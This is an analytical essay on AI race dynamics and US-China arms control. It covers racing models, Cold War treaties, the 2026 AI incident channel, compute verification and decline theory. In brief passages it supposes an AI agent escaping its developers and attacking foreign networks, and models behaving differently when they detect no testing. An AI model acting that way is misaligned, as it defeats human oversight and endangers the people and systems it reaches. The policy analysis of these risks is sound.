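- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

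Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth *s*, the chance that the AI works, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. It keeps cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at *s* = ½, where the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

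With five teams, the gain from cutting safety is the same, but each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the loss is 0.01 × ⅕. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Carelessness matters only if the careless team wins, so a team that probably won't win has less to lose by it.

The calculation changes if every team can see the others' skill. Suppose that one team's skill is 0.7 and the other's is 0.4. The leader can take precautions of 0.3, because even a rival that took none could only draw level. Any more would let the rival overtake it. The leader therefore wins with precautions of 0.3 and a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Two equally skilled teams would take no precautions. On average, the gap between the top two teams is a third of the range of possible skill when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five.

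The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own skill | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's skill | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

These percentages depend on the choice of μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Nobody knows its real value, so the percentages are not forecasts. With μ = 4, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own skill, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. The race is slightly safer with more teams in this case because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

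Still, in most cases two racing teams are safer than five, which supports Waltz against Deutsch and Singer. Hostility also matters. Five teams with moderate enmity and no information face a risk of 60 per cent, not much more than the 50 per cent for two teams that hate each other.

The racers in the model are teams, though, not the states that Waltz counted. If each American and Chinese laboratory decides for itself how careful to be, having only two great powers doesn't reduce the number of racers to two. *Racing to the Precipice* describes encouraging teams to merge as the most promising way to use this result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Governments could counteract this by setting rules for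 all their own companies, but they can't do so in the rival's country.

It is reasonable to doubt that every precaution slows development. Some safety work makes a model more useful, since customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) similarly argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create electric-car companies such as Tesla and BYD. Speed and safety probably conflict most over precautions that customers never notice, such as spending three months checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects no signs of testing.

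### Whether a bigger lead makes the leader careful

The model also contains an argument for American export controls. When all competitors know each other's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead lets it take more precautions. Suppose full precautions would delay a laboratory by a year, and each side considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. A leader six months ahead would then take half of the possible precautions, and one a year ahead could take them all.

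Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that he wanted the United States to stay well ahead so that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment. They reply that this assumes the government wants to do so, and they find little sign that the Trump administration does. The teams in the model fear a disaster as much as defeat, but a leader that doesn't believe in the danger would keep its lead.

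The side that is behind may not show the restraint the leader hopes for either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. The laggard waits until it has caught up if it is weak or if the two states are only moderately hostile. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy has more reason to gamble. China is a capable laggard, so on this account its restraint depends heavily on how hostile it and the United States are to each other. Chip controls may both widen the American lead and increase the hostility, and we can't tell from the models which effect is larger.

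### What knowledge of the rival does

In the Oxford model, ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge. This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) relax this assumption, so that a small lead improves the chance of winning but does not guarantee it. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. On balance, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless even small leads are nearly decisive.

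I expect AI to be less decisive than the Oxford model assumes, at least for now, because a laboratory that falls a few months behind usually catches up. The model's assumption would become more realistic if a small lead let one side's AI rapidly improve itself.

Overestimating a rival's strength is worse than either knowing it or being ignorant of it. Trager and his co-authors cite an earlier finding that a state which overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and raises the risk for everyone. Something similar happened during the Second World War, when physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. By 1942, the German army had given up on building a bomb during the war. When this became clear in late 1944, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project for that reason.

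Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely in AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models secrecy as a delay before rivals can observe a company's internal progress.

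### When a country joins a race it would not start

Fudenberg and Koh also found that two firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. To see why, suppose two countries are competing, and that being the only winner is worth 1 while losing, or a disaster, is worth 0. If both hold back, or both race without a disaster, each can expect 0.5. If either races, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that ruins both.

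| What the two countries do | Value to the first, *d* = 40% | Value to the first, *d* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first races | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both race | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Only the second races | 0 | 0 |

At a risk of 40 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. At 60 per cent, neither wants to start, but a country that believes the other is already racing still does better to join, since 0.2 is more than zero. It faces the risk of disaster either way, so that risk no longer affects its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls its core finding a "cancellation effect" and reports that it also holds with more than two racers.

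Recent papers disagree about which column is closer to the truth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, like the 40 per cent column, and concludes that rivalry drives safety down to the minimum. It assumes that each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula leaves out a shared disaster, so the pessimistic conclusion follows largely from the assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium instead, though in its model each country chooses only once, between two options. Which view is right depends on how likely each government thinks a disaster is, and their estimates may differ. If one puts the risk at 60 per cent and the other at 5, the second will race and the first will feel forced to follow.

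### Whether the two countries are in one race

If a country will join a race it would not have started, it matters a lot whether its rival is really racing. American leaders usually talk as if China is. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

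Politicians have also used the race to argue against domestic regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate later removed. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. They saw state consumer laws as helping China, much as Nixon had counted a domestic reform as a victory over the Soviet Union. Abiri's best objection is that leads in AI are too short to justify the sacrifice. The gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its rules would gain an advantage of only a few months.

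Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, argues that American companies are trying to build the most capable general systems, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through factories, public services and robots. Chinese policy offers considerable support for this view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country can meet these targets with models some way behind the frontier. In September 2025 China's internet regulator also reportedly told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which a government rushing to build superintelligence would probably not have done.

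Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when officials see regulation as a threat to national security. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests it is not determined to win.

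That case counts strongly against the claim that Beijing has a crash programme for superintelligence, but less strongly against the claim that Chinese laboratories are racing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual aim of a three-year, 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) spending programme that was already under way. China's smaller share of the world's compute doesn't show a lack of interest, because export controls limit that share.

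Public statements are also a poor guide to what a government is doing in secret. After the American Moon landing, the Soviet Union claimed it had never been racing to send people there, and many Westerners believed it. But it had built a giant Moon rocket, the N1, which failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. It admitted this only in the late 1980s. Americans can therefore miss a real race as well as imagine one, as they did with the German bomb and the missile gap.

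The clearest race at present is among companies, and several of the leaders are American. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The policy applies to American rivals as well as Chinese ones. An American government that wanted more caution could therefore make considerable progress by regulating its own companies, whatever China did, though at some risk of falling behind.

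Waltz would have expected a one-sided race to become two-sided. He thought that two rivals imitate each other, and Chinese officials can read American speeches about winning. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start racing because Americans insist that it already is. The small example above shows the same danger. At a 60 per cent risk of disaster, neither country would begin a race, but either would do so if it mistakenly believed that the other had begun.

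## Striking agreements when there are only two parties

If two countries race only because each fears the other, both would gain from an agreement to slow down. Waltz thought two great powers were more likely to reach such agreements than five, and he based much of his reasoning on how firms behave in markets with few sellers.

### Why a pair bargains more easily

Suppose that three powers have to divide something worth 100, and that any two of them can impose a division on the third. If A and B settle on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A, left with nothing, can then offer C 50 to abandon B. No division is stable, because whoever gets least can always offer one of the others more. Two powers don't have this problem, since neither can get a better offer elsewhere. Waltz similarly argued that when there are several great powers, negotiators have to consider how a bargain will affect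 later alliances, and any two powers that agree must wonder whether a third will wreck the deal.

Waltz also expected two powers to learn to tolerate each other. If a town has two petrol stations that keep their prices high and one loses customers, its owner knows who undercut it. With five stations, the owner may have to guess, and a price cut in reply punishes all four competitors. The economist William Fellner had argued that a few firms can learn over the years to tolerate each other without signing anything, and Waltz adopted the idea. The superpowers came to tolerate each other's spy satellites in this way, although the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960.

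A small example shows when two rivals would keep an agreement to hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 a year while both hold back and 1 a year while both race. A country that races in secret gets 5 a year until the other notices, and after that both race. Let *d* be the value a country puts on a payoff next year, as a fraction of the same payoff now. If the other side notices after one year, holding back is the better choice when *d* is at least 0.5. If the other side takes two years to notice, *d* must be at least 0.71. Patience and quick detection both help, and one rival is easier to watch than four. But patience does not help if a year of secret racing would win the contest for good.

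Patience can also delay a deal. The longer an agreement will last, the more its terms matter, so a patient government has reason to hold out for better ones. This may partly explain why the superpowers, although each had only one other party to deal with, set no limits on their long-range nuclear missiles until 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima.

### Two ways to limit arms

Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* that even modest disarmament is possible only if the country that would win the arms race is willing to hold back, or if the two main rivals can deal with each other without worrying much about anyone else's weapons.

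His example of a winner holding back was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. In 1916 Congress had approved a building programme that would have given the United States the world's most powerful fleet, and Britain was too deep in debt after the First World War to keep up. When the conference opened, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them still under construction, and listed the British and Japanese ships that should go too. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of these ships, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The likely losers agreed because an unlimited race would have left them worse off.

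The United States gave up less than it seemed to, since Congress had become reluctant to pay for the ships. Hughes also had an unusual advantage, because American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams and knew that its delegates, who were asking for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, could accept 60. The treaty also had five signatories rather than two. A leader can hold back in a world with any number of great powers, so the only one of Waltz's conditions tied to bipolarity is the freedom to ignore third parties.

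Waltz cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. Each worried that if one built defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. But defences too weak to stop a superpower could still stop a small attack by a third country. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had justified a missile defence system as protection against China. Five years later both superpowers accepted tight limits on such protection because the Chinese force was tiny compared with theirs.

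Later events support Waltz on this point. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing the danger of attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. Washington and Moscow were on better terms than in 1972, but the United States could no longer ignore threats from third parties.

The 1963 test ban also shows that two dominant powers could sustain an agreement when other powers refused to join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb the next year, but the treaty survived. It permitted underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year to investigate suspicious tremors on Soviet territory,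 and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

Officials presented the test ban as a first step towards larger agreements. Waltz warned that first steps had not led to second and third ones. Governments usually begin with the concessions that matter least to them, so an early success is little evidence that they will give up something valuable. An agreement can also shift an arms race to weapons it does not limit. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers, and then both put more warheads on each missile.

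Waltz wrote this before the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which eliminated thousands of weapons. The treaties count against the warning to some extent, since their negotiators built on decades of earlier talks. But they came as Mikhail Gorbachev was winding down the rivalry, so they don't show that small agreements lead to large ones while a contest is still fierce.

### When a gain for both is worth nothing to either

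The strongest objection to Waltz's view of bargaining starts from one of his own premises, that insecure states ask who will gain more from a deal, not just whether both will gain. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

Suppose a deal is worth 3 to each state that signs it, and states care only about their lead over the average of the others. With two states, both gain 3, so neither's lead changes and the deal is worthless to both. If two of four states sign, each gains 3 while the other three gain an average of 1 (3 for its partner and 0 for each outsider), so each signatory's lead grows by 2.

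| Number of states | Average gain of the others | Value of the deal to each signatory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The outsiders fall behind, so they have a reason to make deals of their own. On these assumptions, two is the worst number of parties for cooperation, whereas Waltz believed it was the best.

Few governments care only about their lead. If each state gives equal weight to its own gain and to its lead, the same deal between two states is worth 1.5 to each. The trouble returns when the gains are unequal. If A gets 4 and B gets 2, B's loss of position cancels out its gain, and B will refuse if it gives position any more weight. Snidal adds that relative gains matter much less outside a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

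Joseph Grieco, a realist, made the case for taking relative gains seriously in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that liberal theorists had misread realism by assuming that states mainly feared being cheated, a problem they thought international institutions could solve by exposing cheats. Grieco replied that a state may refuse even a deal that everyone would keep if its partner gains more and could use the extra strength against it later. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap.

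By this formula, an equal deal keeps its full value of 3 even between two bitter rivals, because neither gains more than the other. The unequal deal is worth 2 − 2*k* to B, so B refuses it when *k* is greater than 1. In Grieco's account, states want to avoid falling behind rather than to win. If he is right about their motives, the zero in the two-state case disappears.

The argument continued in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Robert Powell's model made concern about relative gains depend on whether a state could use its gain to win a war. Grieco was less critical of this model, but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal and Powell both defended their models.

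Snidal's arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that states compare themselves equally with all the others. This is doubtful for the same reason as Deutsch and Singer's similar assumption about attention. A state with one dangerous enemy will measure itself mainly against that enemy, however many other countries there are. France in 1910 would have had little reason to welcome a deal that strengthened it against Italy but strengthened Germany more. Two bitter rivals may therefore find it almost as hard to cooperate in a world of five powers as in a world of two.

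The pure version of the argument, in which a government cares only about its lead, does not fit AI disasters, because no actual government would be indifferent to one that ruined both countries equally. Agreements that only prevent accidents should therefore be possible even between states that watch each other's gains closely. Agreements to slow down are harder because they can change who is ahead.

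### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have mainly made the easier kind of agreement. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, at a summit in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by doing so, since neither government wanted to give a machine that decision. Compliance would also be very hard to check, and the agreement does not settle how much a president with ten minutes to decide may rely on software that interprets the warning signals.

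Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, his second meeting with Donald Trump that year, produced more. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had discussed AI during trade talks before the visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, which will next meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

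The two governments use different names for the talks. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text still says "AI". The difference matters little for now, but it could become a problem if one side thinks the talks cover all AI and the other thinks they cover only the most advanced systems.

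The incident channel is the most substantial part of the agreement. It has a close precedent in a 1971 accord in which the superpowers promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar warning about AI could be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington quickly explained what had happened.

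The channel's value depends on details that the governments have not published. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Its value also depends on whether each side answers the other. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government whose AI has caused an accident also has a reason not to send an alert, because doing so reveals a weakness and perhaps a capability.

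The dialogue's stated purpose is somewhat broader. Before a November summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings while the competition continued. Sharing test methods requires little of each side and doesn't obviously favour either, so it should be possible despite concern about relative gains, but it doesn't restrict either side.

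China's public position sounds more favourable to restraint. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But calling for human control does not commit China to any limit on what it builds, and its government later described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

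Beijing also wants a forum that includes many more countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, which would give developing countries a voice and China a large group of friendly members. Waltz would expect it to be a poor place to negotiate limits on the United States and China, since each additional member brings its own interests.

### Whether the leader will hold back

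The United States would probably win a long race for compute, so its willingness to hold back matters most for Waltz's comparison with 1922. Some of the people building its most advanced models say they want to hold back. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of other leading companies backed him.

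Trump called the demands for more control a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Steinbock (2026) in *Global AI Race and Existential Risks*. After meeting Xi, he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. He wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The companies likely to win the race are therefore more willing to hold back than the government that would have to sign a treaty.

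In November Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and that lets the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. At the end of the month OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time.

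The two proposals would affect the American lead over China differently. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and both countries adopt the same rule. If every new model has to wait three months, the Chinese laboratories stay about six months behind. If nobody may go beyond a fixed level of ability, the Chinese laboratories catch up six months after the Americans reach it, and the two sides stay level for as long as the limit lasts.

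Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), an essay published by the University of Technology Sydney, that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind. If both governments care about relative gains, Washington should prefer waiting periods and Beijing should prefer ceilings. The Washington Naval Treaty suggests that a follower may reject a rule that keeps it behind. Many Japanese officers resented the treaty's 60 per cent ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

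The United States could also adopt a waiting period alone. If much stronger models appeared twice a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay American laboratories by four to six months annually. China is about four to nine months behind, so the American lead could disappear in eight months to a little over two years. The lead would probably shrink more slowly than that, because the laboratories could do other research while they waited, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from. The United States could therefore hold back for a while without an agreement, but not indefinitely.

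### What each side could check

Cold War agreements worked best where each side could check on the other from a distance. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites for verification, and both parties promised not to interfere with them. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year as the ABM Treaty, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

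An AI agreement could include some promises as easy to check as limits on radars and others as hard to check as limits on laboratory work.

| What an agreement might limit | How a rival could check | What might escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| The largest data centres | Satellite images, power use, records of chip sales | Small sites, capacity rented abroad |
| The size of training runs | Inspectors, records kept by the chips | Gains from better methods |
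| The release of untested models | Running the tests again on released models | Models that a company uses only internally |
| The use of AI to build better AI | Evaluators inside the laboratory | Nearly everything, without such access |
| Automated control of nuclear weapons | Very little | A change of software |

Satellites can find the largest data centres, but a country may not need one to cheat. About 8,000 H100s, a tenth of Horinger's capacity, could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in a year, which is more calculations than most of this year's Claude models needed. With cooling, those chips would draw about 11 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre, so a secret run would be difficult to detect by satellite. By the time such a slow run finished, though, the most advanced models might be well ahead of it. A limit on very large, fast projects is therefore much easier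 to check than a limit on all runs of 10²⁶ calculations.

Researchers have suggested ways to check what a data centre is used for without monitoring everything it does. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the weights of the model being trained. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run. The inspectors would repeat a short stretch of the run from one snapshot and check whether the result matched the next. They could then confirm the developer's account using a small fraction of the computing power the original run required.

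The inspectors would have to know where the chips were and trust that nobody had tampered with them, which will be difficult between the United States and China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip sold there, so Beijing is unlikely to welcome American chips that keep records for foreign inspectors. American inspectors would be just as suspicious of Chinese chips.

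Inspections can also reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many agreements fail because any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose the inspected state to attack. AI makes this problem worse because inspectors could bring back the technology itself, which they cannot do with a missile. A rival could use a better training method as soon as its inspectors learned it, and stolen weights would give it the whole model. The most useful inspections would take place in the laboratories, where each side has the most to lose by letting the other in.

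Measuring the models themselves is also difficult. Altman and Brockman suggested basing their limits on perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan objected that companies could easily game this measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The superpowers' freeze on launchers failed in much the same way when both sides added warheads.

In the earlier example, an agreement held only if each side could detect cheating before the cheater gained an advantage. If a laboratory can produce a much better model in a few months, and that model speeds up work on the next, the other side may detect cheating too late. So monitoring may need to be in place before either side trusts limits on AI.

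### Third countries and published models

The two governments can still largely ignore third parties at the frontier, because no other country has nearly as much compute. They could agree to a delay of several months with little risk that a French or Indian laboratory would overtake them both.

If the delay were longer, though, many governments and companies could reach the agreed limit and go past it while the two strongest countries were still holding back. Suppose a model at that limit costs $1 billion to build, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year as methods and chips improve. It would cost about $110 million after two years and about $37 million after three. The Cold War superpowers faced a similar risk from the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1968 they jointly sponsored a treaty to keep other countries from building them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be joint control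 of advanced chips, but the United States and China now use their export controls mainly against each other.

Open-weight models are a more immediate complication. They matter more for agreements about misuse than for who leads the race, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. The two governments could agree to test future models before release, but the burden would be uneven. Chinese companies win customers and influence abroad by publishing their weights, which the leading American laboratories do not do. China would therefore lose more from a rule against publishing powerful models, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return.

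Quarrels over third parties can also interrupt talks between the two powers. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It has also refused to join nuclear negotiations between the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could make the same argument against equal limits on AI while it has much less compute than the United States.

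Steinbock's answer is to include more countries from the start, because others could see an effort led from the United States as a weapon against them. A possible compromise is to follow the example of the test ban, which three governments negotiated and more than a hundred others later joined. Two parties can settle the hard questions faster and then invite the rest, though countries that didn't help write the rules may see little reason to obey them.

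Cyber incidents will require other countries' help sooner. Zhang and Du argue that the United States and China both want to contain AI-driven attacks before they spread through third countries and shared software, and that doing so requires neither trust nor a slowdown in AI development. But an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California may be running on rented servers in Frankfurt or Singapore a day later. A call from Washington to Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but someone in Germany or Singapore would still have to shut down the servers.

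## What happens when one of two powers expects to fall behind

Waltz counts the great powers at one moment and leaves out whether each is gaining or losing power. In a bipolar world, two equal powers that expect to stay equal have little reason to fight. But if one of them expects to be half as strong as the other in ten years, it may prefer a war now, while its chances are still even, so this kind of bipolar world looks much more dangerous.

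### Copeland's theory of decline

Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, raised this objection in a 1996 article and developed it in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He defines a major war as one in which all the great powers fight all-out and at least one might cease to exist as a state. He argues that strong states usually start such wars, and do so because they expect a deep decline. A rising state has no reason to hurry, since its chances of winning improve with every year of peace.

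Copeland distinguishes military power from economic power and from potential power, which is the population, territory and resources a country could later turn into strength. A state with the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival is in the most dangerous position, because reforms at home are unlikely to keep it ahead. Germany in 1914 is a central example. Russia had more than twice as many people and was building railways towards the German border, and German generals thought that by about 1917 it would be too strong to beat. According to Wikisum's *Copeland*, student notes on his book, he holds that Germany deliberately provoked the crisis of 1914 and tried to make Russia look responsible. Many historians doubt that the German government had such a clear plan.

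A government facing decline can make concessions, do nothing, contain its rival, start a crisis or, most harshly, go to war. Copeland assumes that it picks whichever gives it the best chance of survival. Harsher responses make more sense when the decline looks deep and certain, and when they seem likely to stop it. The main reason for caution is that a crisis can escalate beyond the government's control.

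The number of great powers affects how strong a state must be to risk attacking another. With five, an attacker has to be much stronger than any single rival, because the others may combine against it. Even if they stay out, a long war would weaken the attacker relative to them. With two, the attacker has one opponent to beat, and no third state is strong enough to rescue the victim or profit from the fighting. Copeland concludes that in a bipolar world a state may attack even if it is only equal to its rival or slightly weaker. Waltz welcomed the absence of strong third parties because it freed the superpowers from their allies, but it also removes a reason for a declining power not to attack.

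### Three earlier pairs

Copeland tests his claim on three pairs of powers from before the modern period. Each pair went to war, which would count against Waltz's argument if all three systems were really bipolar.

- **Sparta and Athens, 431 BC.** The Greek historian Thucydides thought that the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made the war inevitable. Sparta was stronger on land and Athens at sea, so neither was clearly superior.
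- **Carthage and Rome, 218 BC.** Carthage had lost Sicily and Sardinia to Rome, which could call on far more soldiers. The Carthaginian general Hannibal captured Saguntum, a Spanish town friendly to Rome, and then invaded Italy.
- **France and the Habsburgs, 1521.** Charles V had inherited Spain, the Netherlands and Austria and won election as Holy Roman Emperor, so his lands nearly surrounded France. The French king, Francis I, went to war with him two years after the election.

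The first case has several difficulties. The historian Donald Kagan argued that Athenian power had largely stopped growing before the war. Corinth also pressed its ally Sparta to fight and hinted that it might find another protector. This pressure from an ally looks more like Waltz's account of 1914. And a third power, Persia, did profit from the war. It paid for the fleet that finally defeated Athens, and later regained control of the Greek cities on its coast.

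The other two cases fit no better. Carthage had been conquering much of Spain for almost twenty years before Hannibal's invasion, so it may have been recovering rather than declining. The Ottoman Empire was clearly a great power in 1521. It took Belgrade that year, defeated Hungary five years later and reached Vienna in 1529, helped by the quarrel between its Christian rivals.

These cases show that two leading rivals can fight each other to exhaustion, but they are weaker evidence about bipolar worlds, because each also had at least one strong power outside the rivalry. The Cold War remains the best evidence for both sides of the argument.

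### Berlin and Cuba

The superpowers never fought each other, so Copeland uses their crises as evidence. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin while the Western powers were rebuilding western Germany as a separate state. In 1961 East Germany was losing doctors, engineers and skilled workers through West Berlin, and about 2.7 million people had left the country since 1949. Khrushchev threatened Western access to the city, and the East Germans built the Wall. Copeland argues that in both years Moscow accepted a risk of war because it expected its position to get worse.

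He argues that fear of decline drove both sides in the Cuban crisis of 1962. In his account, the Soviet Union sent its missiles because it was falling behind, and President Kennedy then risked war to remove them before they could shift the balance against the United States. The evidence that Kennedy feared such a shift is mixed. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told him at the time that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all, and Kennedy also worried about looking weak.

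Waltz explained these crises by the superpowers' habit of reacting to everything. If he was right, the crises should have been spread fairly evenly over the Cold War. Most of the worst came before 1963, when the military balance was shifting quickly, which fits Copeland's theory better. But it also fits the view that large nuclear arsenals calmed both sides down.

### Why a promise does not solve the problem

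It may seem that the rising state could simply buy off the declining one. A small example shows why this can fail.

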